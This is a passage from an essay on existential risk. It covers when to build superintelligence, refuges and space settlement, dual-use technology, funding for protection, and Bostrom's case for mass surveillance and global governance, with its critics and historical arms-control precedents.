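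Suppose superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, and two other technologies carry 5 per cent each. If the other two come first, the chance of surviving all three is about 81 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and makes the others harmless, the chance is 90 per cent. The civilization would then have to survive only the danger from superintelligence, whereas the filter claim implies that it must survive all three.

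Nielsen objects that a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, in which case its early arrival would make the other technologies more dangerous. The argument also assumes that superintelligence would be no safer if it came later. If the risk from superintelligence is 30 per cent now but would fall to 10 per cent by the time the other two technologies had arrived, the chance of survival is 70 per cent if it comes first and 81 per cent if it comes last.

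In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guessed that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research would reduce this by about one percentage point. Ord's 2020 estimates for every danger except AI add up to about 9 per cent over a century, or 0.09 percentage points a year. On these figures, delaying superintelligence by a year removes about eleven times as much risk as it adds. The estimates are rough, but delay would still reduce total risk if safety research were only a fifth as productive.

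In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reaches a very different conclusion by considering only what is best for people alive today. He compares building superintelligence, which might cure aging, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If people would live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and 1,400 if they survive its launch, launching it immediately increases life expectancy even if the chance that it kills everyone is 97 per cent. If it would add only 20 years, that chance must be below 33 per cent.

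Safety research can still make it worth waiting. Let P be the current risk that a launch would kill everyone, and r the rate at which safety research reduces P. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate without superintelligence and m₁ the rate with it. In Bostrom's basic model, people should keep waiting as long as

P × (m₀ + r) > m₀ − m₁.

The table applies this rule to a launch that would have a 50 per cent risk today.

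| Fall in risk each year, as a share of what remains | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

In this model, very slow safety research favors launching at once, because people would die while waiting for little improvement. Very fast research also favors a fairly early launch, because the work is soon finished.

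Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive once developers have the finished system to study. He therefore suggests moving quickly toward the capability and then pausing before full deployment, usually for a few months to a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This would be difficult because developers would have to stop just when they were closest to the rewards. Bostrom notes that the leading company is probably only a few months ahead of its competitors, which would leave it little time to pause alone. He also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into secret military programs or letting computing power accumulate until progress resumed with a dangerous jump.

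The result depends heavily on whose interests count. Suppose we care only about humanity's survival, and replace the ordinary death rate with a state risk of 0.1 per cent a year from other dangers. If safety research reduces the technology's own risk by 10 per cent a year, the best wait rises from about 9 years to about 38, and humanity's chance of survival rises from 81 to 95 per cent. Bostrom left this kind of analysis for future work.

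In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström strongly criticized that choice. He argues that most people would not accept even a small chance of human extinction in exchange for a much longer life, partly because they care about future generations. He also thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's people. A reply in an online discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* defended the paper's analysis as one part of a more complete moral view. It is reasonable to use the analysis that way, but because it leaves out everyone not yet born, it cannot by itself settle when to risk humanity's whole future.

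Safety research may also lead people to take more risks. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* warns that developers who care mainly about their own survival would launch AGI at a higher risk than is good for humanity. A technique that reduced the risk from 60 to 30 per cent could lead such a developer to launch instead of waiting.

### Refuges and space settlement

If protection arrives too late, humanity may still recover. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive it. Humanity goes extinct only if all three fail. If prevention has a 10 per cent chance of failing, response has a 20 per cent chance of failing once prevention has failed, and resilience has a 5 per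 cent chance of failing once both have failed, the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent. Halving any one of these chances halves the risk.

A refuge can improve resilience. It might be a remote island or a sealed shelter with food, seeds, tools and enough people to start again. Submarine crews and Antarctic stations are already somewhat isolated, but they could not support themselves for long.

Settlements on other planets could offer more complete separation, but only once they can survive without supplies from Earth, which will not be possible for a long time. The value of either kind of refuge depends on the threat.

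| Threat | Refuge on Earth | Self-sustaining settlement in space |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered virus | Useful if it closes before the virus arrives | Useful, since a journey of months acts as a quarantine |
| Nuclear war | Useful | Useful unless the war spreads there |
| Mirror bacteria | Useful only if people can stay sealed in indefinitely | Useful if no ship brings the bacteria |
| Physics accident that destroys the Earth | Useless | Useful unless the effect spreads through space |
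| Hostile superintelligence | Probably useless | Probably useless, since it could follow |

Shelters on Earth would probably provide most of the protection that a Mars settlement would offer against war or an asteroid, at a far lower cost. Even a badly damaged Earth would be much easier to live on than Mars.

A second planet also offers little protection against dangers that threaten both. Suppose Earth and Mars each have a 10 per cent chance of destruction in a given century. If the dangers are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 per cent. If a shared danger accounts for half of each planet's risk, the chance is about 5 per cent, and adding more planets hardly reduces it.

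Refuges are most useful against a danger that passes, such as a virus that dies out when it has no more people to infect. They would not end a danger like easy nukes, because they do not remove the technology that caused the disaster.

### Dual use and poor foresight

People often disagree about whether a technology is defensive. Nielsen gives the example of a missile shield, which seems purely protective but, if it works well, may make a country more willing to attack first because it has less to fear from retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an aggressor who plans to release a virus and protect only its own side. Bostrom warns against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate, while others see geoengineering as protection against warming. Sagan pointed out that a system for pushing asteroids away from the Earth could also push one toward it.

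The principle is still useful despite these cases. Fire-resistant building materials and clean indoor air, for example, protect people and are hard to turn into weapons. For less obvious cases, Nielsen recommends that independent people regularly reassess whether a technology still reduces risk. Without these reassessments, a funder who had classified missile defence as protective could keep funding it even if it made war more likely.

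Poor foresight creates a related difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma after the British scholar David Collingridge. While a technology is new, people can still change how it develops, but they do not know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers depend on it, and changing it is expensive. Low-emission energy shows that late action can still help with a danger that builds up slowly, but late action would not help with a weapon that caused a catastrophe in its first year.

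Broad defences partly avoid the dilemma because they require less prediction. Someone installing air filters does not need to know which virus will come next. Nobody has found an equally general defence against superintelligence or physics experiments with unknown effects.

### Paying for protection

Markets underfund everyday protection as well as the prevention of extinction. Suppose cleaner air in an office costs $100 per worker, and saves the employer $60 in sick leave and everyone else $80 in avoided infections. The employer will not buy it, even though it is worth $140 in total. Nielsen notes that economists' classic remedy is to tax activities that harm others, and suggests considering an "AI danger tax" modeled on a carbon tax.

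Such a tax is much easier to set for harm that is already happening than for a catastrophe that may never come. Legal liability has a similar weakness. A company that could be sued for a data breach will try to prevent one, but no court could award damages after human extinction.

Governments and donors can also pay for protection directly. Buterin is especially concerned about open-source projects, which may benefit everyone and still earn nothing. He has supported quadratic funding, which gives more matching money to a project with many small donors than to one with a few large donors. Critics found that this favoured popular projects over obscure but essential ones. In Buterin's newer scheme, jurors compare how much two projects contributed to a third, and competing AI models extend those judgments to thousands of other cases. The scheme rewards past usefulness, but a defence against something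 that has never happened has no record of use.

### When defence never catches up

Changing the order of inventions helps only if adequate protection is possible. Bostrom acknowledges that differential technological development does not solve vulnerabilities in which destruction still has the advantage over protection at technological maturity. If the weapon with a 2 per cent monthly risk had no possible defence, a civilization would have about a 9 per cent chance of surviving the ten years after its invention. Delaying the weapon by two years would add two years of safety but would not improve those odds.

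A delay could still help if people used it to prepare in other ways. If nobody can block a weapon, people would have to stop attackers before they act or remove states' reasons to use it. Bostrom therefore turns to much stronger policing and global governance for the dangers that better timing cannot prevent.

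## Proposals for mass surveillance and strong global governance

If nobody can defend against a weapon, people have to prevent its use. Bostrom finds that each of the usual ways of doing this works only in some cases. For example, secrecy, control of materials and the threat of punishment would all fail if nuclear weapons were easy to make. He concludes that general protection would require preventive policing and global governance beyond what any government or international body can now provide.

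### Two missing capacities

One proposal is preventive policing that almost never fails. It would let a state stop any person or small group from carrying out a gravely illegal act, including people whom no penalty could deter. The other is global governance strong enough to settle the gravest disputes between states, even when a state has a powerful incentive to break an agreement or refuse to sign one.

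| Vulnerability | Preventive policing | Global governance |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy (Type 1) | Essential | Needed if some states will not police their own people |
| Powerful states gain from attacking (Type 2a) | Little direct help, and possibly harmful | Essential |
| Many small harms add up (Type 2b) | Needed only if the harmful acts are hard to see | Needed to make reluctant states take part |
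| A hidden accident (Type 0) | Little help | Could make everyone observe a halt, if somebody sees the danger |

Policing at home could make conflict between states worse, because the bloodiest wars have depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own populations. Policing does not need to be perfect to limit slow damage such as global warming, since a government can fine polluters afterwards and tolerate a few cheats.

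Preventing the release of an engineered virus that could kill billions would require both mass surveillance and strong global governance. Every state would have to monitor its own population, and something would have to compel the states that refused. Bostrom compares even an otherwise well-governed country that refused, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, to a failed state that shelters pirates. If 8,000 people worldwide wanted to release such a virus, and countries with 5 per cent of the world's population refused to take part, about 400 of those people would be unmonitored.

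### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing might look like. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. Both AI and people monitor the officers. Wearers may remove the tag only where other sensors cover them. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how people might use such a system.

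Bostrom estimates that if the cost fell to about $140 a person each year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For today's 8.3 billion people, this would cost about $1.16 trillion a year. World output is now a little over $120 trillion at market exchange rates, so the share is about 0.95 per cent. Measured by purchasing power, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries, output is roughly $215 trillion and the share is a little over 0.5 per cent. When he published the estimate in 2019, it was true only by purchasing power, because the share at market rates was about 1.2 per cent.

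Market exchange rates are the better measure for cameras and chips, which countries buy at world prices, and purchasing power is better for the wages of local officers. By either measure, the share of output required varies widely between countries. In the poorest, where output per person is only a few hundred dollars a year, $140 could be a quarter of that output or more. The budget is also tight, at 1.6 cents per person per hour to cover equipment, data transmission, analysis and staff.

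Software that describes what a person in a video is doing was fairly crude in 2019 and is now an ordinary product, though nobody has shown that it can recognize preparations for mass murder. Legal limits have developed more slowly. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) warned that even democracies with strong courts often fail to protect people's rights in their surveillance programs, and that buying the technology from private companies can legitimize practices that would be unlawful if the state carried them out directly. Since February 2025, the European Union has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. The terrorism exception would presumably cover preventing mass destruction.

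### Building it before the threat

Bostrom argues that waiting for a clear threat could be fatal. A laboratory might publish a result one week and a blogger explain the next how anyone could use it to kill millions. That could leave only hours or days to respond, but a reliable surveillance system would take many years to build.

International agreement is also slow, even when everyone accepts the danger. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that their arsenals could destroy them, yet decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament. Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over $10 trillion on those arsenals.

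Bostrom therefore suggests that a government might build the capacity for mass surveillance in advance and leave most of it switched off. This would be dangerous, since a later government could switch it on for its own purposes. Bostrom replies that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. He thinks that if terrorists had destroyed a few cities, the public might strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

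That is a good argument for planning ahead, but a system that is mostly switched off gets little use, so the first real test of its near-perfect reliability might be the attack it was meant to stop.

Bostrom offers one reason in favour of surveillance and global governance, whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the vulnerable world hypothesis is true. He does not recommend the Panopticon or say that these measures would be good on balance. He says almost nothing about their downsides because they are already well known, and warns readers not to infer that they are weak. In an online discussion of *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a commenter complained that critics often miss these qualifications, and added that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only for something like an easily made pandemic virus. The complaint is fair, but the addition makes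 Bostrom's claim too narrow, since he says that a *general* ability to handle easy mass destruction would require real-time surveillance of the whole world.

His reason also supports something less than a world government with broad powers, namely the ability to suppress acts that almost everyone condemns and to prevent disputes that could devastate civilization. It does not require the authority to be legitimate. Under the hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency would be enough.

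### False alarms and missed plotters

Suppose that 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass destruction, and that software screens everyone, correctly flagging 99.9 per cent of plotters and correctly clearing 99.9 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 7,992 plotters and about 8 million innocent people, so a flagged person would have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a plotter.

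The harm from false alarms depends on how the police respond to them. If an officer spends ten minutes reviewing the footage for each alarm, 8 million alarms take about 1.3 million hours, a day's work for roughly 170,000 people. The world could employ that many reviewers even if the software produced 8 million alarms every day. But if the police arrested everyone the software flagged, they would imprison a thousand innocent people for each plotter, ten times the ratio that Bostrom thinks a terrified public would accept.

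A second test with the same accuracy would reduce the false alarms to about 8,000, but only if the two tests' errors were unrelated. If one program wrongly flagged a chemistry teacher, the other probably would too.

The missed plotters are a harder problem. The first test misses eight people, and the two tests together miss sixteen. Civilization could survive sixteen people who bomb cities, but perhaps not even one who releases an engineered virus. For a 90 per cent chance of catching all 8,000 plotters, the chance of missing each one could be no higher than about 1 in 76,000. Some plotters would also study the system to learn what it overlooks, and others would try to become freedom officers.

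### Permanent tyranny

A government that could prevent almost any crime could also prevent almost any rebellion. If it ruled the world and lasted, it would permanently destroy most of humanity's potential, which is by definition an existential catastrophe. *Singleton*, an online essay on world government, finds that a single government would reduce most of the large risks to humanity but introduce the risk of a stable tyranny with mass surveillance.

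The economist Bryan Caplan, quoted in Econlib (2008), estimated a 5 per cent chance, admittedly a guess, that a totalitarian world government would emerge within a thousand years and then last for a thousand years or more. In an earlier extract in Econlib (2005), he argues that totalitarian states are most fragile when power passes to a new leader. They could try to raise successors who never doubt the system, but they have to let these people learn from freer countries or fall behind their rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so it would not face this choice. Caplan therefore warned that people who want a world government in order to prevent catastrophes could bring about something worse.

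*Stable totalitarianism* considers this a smaller risk, because a totalitarian regime would have to gain control of much of the world and then entrench itself, and both steps are unlikely. But if a working Panopticon were already under global control, much of both steps would be complete.

Suppose that surveillance removed 80 per cent of the existential risk from easily made weapons but added a 5 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. Surveillance would then reduce the total risk only if the initial existential risk from those weapons was more than about 6 per cent. The case for surveillance is weaker still for dangers that only just meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, such as a plague that killed 15 per cent of people, because humanity could recover from them but not from a permanent tyranny.

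Surveillance could do great harm without leading to tyranny. Bostrom acknowledges that people who think everything they do is being recorded may become cautious and conventional, and that a majority could use the system to impose its views on everyone else. New ideas, including scientific ones, often begin as half-formed thoughts that people would be embarrassed to share with an official.

The system would probably also be used for new purposes. Once the cameras exist, using them against tax evasion or protest would cost little more. Bostrom expects the Panopticon to pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime, but his argument from black balls justifies suppressing only the few acts that almost everyone condemns. The financial case therefore depends from the start on using the system beyond its original purpose.

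Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, relaxes favourable assumptions about surveillance one by one and concludes that it is not currently a good idea. Tabarrok thinks a global surveillance state might even increase existential risk. One possible way is that repression creates some of the people who want to destroy civilization, as the astronomer Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*. Ye Wenjie is a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A fictional character is weak evidence, but the mechanism is plausible. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance so that researchers can recognize and avoid dangerous ones.

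### A single point of failure

Hanson agrees in *Will World Government Rot?* that global governance could prevent wars and deal with problems such as climate change, but he warns that a world government's mistakes would affect everyone. If one of today's states adopts a ruinous policy, its neighbors can avoid the mistake, take in its refugees and perhaps overtake it. He adds that large software systems, legal codes, firms and empires tend to grow more tangled and rigid with age, and that a world government might decay in the same way with nothing outside to replace it. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, he worries instead about an effective world government with bad goals, which might keep its residents content and block every rival while humanity slowly declined.

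In a 2018 reply to Bostrom, also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Hanson questioned whether the danger is growing. He had seen no data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, and he quoted Anders Sandberg, who had looked for such a trend without finding a strong one. This is a reasonable objection to claims that individuals are already far deadlier than they used to be. It is weaker against the possibility of a black ball, which could appear suddenly and break any earlier trend.

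Global governance is possible without a world state. The political scientist Daniel Deudney proposes dividing authority over nuclear weapons so that using them would require the agreement of several separate bodies. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, discuss this idea and argue that any system able to settle disputes between states would greatly reduce the risk of extinction, because it would lead to fewer wars between great powers, less pressure to develop weapons carelessly, and more cooperation against shared dangers. They offer this as an answer to Thorstad's question of why the risk should ever fall.

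It is a better explanation than growing wisdom, but it depends on such a system arriving. Jebari and Adler point to several theories of international relations that predict one. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, for example, thinks a world state is inevitable and guesses that it will take about 200 years, which would be too late for any technology likely to arrive this century.

Divided authority would also work better for nuclear weapons than for an engineered virus, because a state can require several keys to use its warheads, but nobody can lock up a technique that a graduate student could learn. There is still no solution for dealing with states that refuse to police such a technique. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists among its open research questions the minimum intervention in other countries needed to keep the world stable.

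### Less intrusive designs

Bostrom suggests "structured transparency" to make surveillance harder to abuse. The system would work only with the permission of several independent parties, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. In one version, the software would send an anonymous clip to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and the police would receive it only if at least ten of them thought it needed investigation. Cryptography now lets police compare encrypted lists of the phones that were near three crime scenes and learn only the numbers that appear on all three.

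Nielsen extends the idea with "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect and stop catastrophic acts while guaranteeing at least as much liberty as people have today. By "provably" he means very strong guarantees, including mathematical proofs where possible and practical safeguards where not. He is hopeful because designers have hardly begun to try the obvious improvements. Most existing surveillance has little outside oversight, no competition and few checks by people with different motives. He is also surprised at how little harm companies such as Apple and Google seem to have done with far more information than the East German secret police had.

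That record is less reassuring than it looks because Apple cannot imprison anyone, its customers can leave, and courts can punish it. A global system for preventing mass destruction would need the power to arrest people and could not let them opt out. Encryption can limit what officials see, but a government could still change the rules about who holds the keys.

Narrower controls avoid most of these problems. Bostrom recommends starting with the fields where black balls seem most likely, by tracking key materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of people in certain laboratories, and protecting whistleblowers. The United States already vets people who work with the most dangerous pathogens. Bostrom notes that someone with bad intentions can move to a country with weaker rules, and that the vetting focuses on samples of microbes even though knowledge and equipment increasingly matter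 more. Such controls would not protect against easy nukes, but governments could adopt them now and would monitor thousands of specialists instead of billions of people.

### What governments have achieved

The Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946, was the most ambitious attempt at global control of a weapon. An international authority would have owned or controlled uranium mines and every dangerous stage of nuclear production, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of violators. The United States promised to give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

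Conditions for international control were in some ways unusually good, because only one country had the weapon, the world had just seen what it could do, and many of its inventors supported such control. Even so, neither side would accept being vulnerable while the other still had a choice. Any plan for global governance of a decisive weapon would face the same problem of which side makes itself vulnerable first.

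Inspection is a more modest goal than strong global governance, and it has worked better. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and it confirmed that South Africa had dismantled its six bombs. But Iraq ran a secret weapons program in the 1980s while inspectors were visiting its declared sites, and North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran restricted inspections, and the agency could no longer verify the country's stock of highly enriched uranium. American and Russian inspectors last visited each other's nuclear bases in 2020, and New START, the treaty that provided for those visits, has since expired.

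The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of successful global governance. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons, which were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has joined. Few companies made the chemicals, substitutes were available, members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries comply. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell soon afterwards. The treaty could survive this breach because the damage built up slowly. The agreement came 13 years after the first scientific warning, which is quick for diplomacy but far too slow for the emergency that Bostrom imagines.

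Biological weapons are the hardest of these cases. Inspectors can measure uranium, and scientists can detect a banned gas from the other side of the world, but a laboratory can grow a dangerous microbe from a tiny sample with the same equipment it uses to make vaccines. The Soviet Union secretly broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification. Yet Bostrom's argument requires control to be most reliable for easily made pathogens.
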